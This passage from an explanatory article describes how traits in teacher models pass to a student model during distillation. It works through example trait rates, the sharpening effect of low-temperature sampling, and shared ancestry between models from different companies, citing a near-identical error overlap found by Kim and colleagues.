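If the trait comes from distillation, several teachers may have inherited it from one ancestor, so a trait that began in one company's model could behave like a shared one. In the earlier example, one teacher showed a trait at a rate of 80 per cent and three at 2 per cent, which gave the student a rate of 21.5 per cent. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 cut that to 7 per cent. If developers had trained two of the other three teachers on the first teacher's answers, and those two had copied the trait fully, the student's rate would be 60.5 per cent, and sampling at the same temperature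 would raise it to 70 per cent.

Teachers trained on the same model's text can share its visible habits even if their weights are unrelated. If the teachers and the student all come from one open base model, hidden traits can also pass between them.

Models from different companies can share either kind of ancestry. Among the models Kim and colleagues examined, one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A developer who used both as separate teachers could be giving one set of habits double weight.
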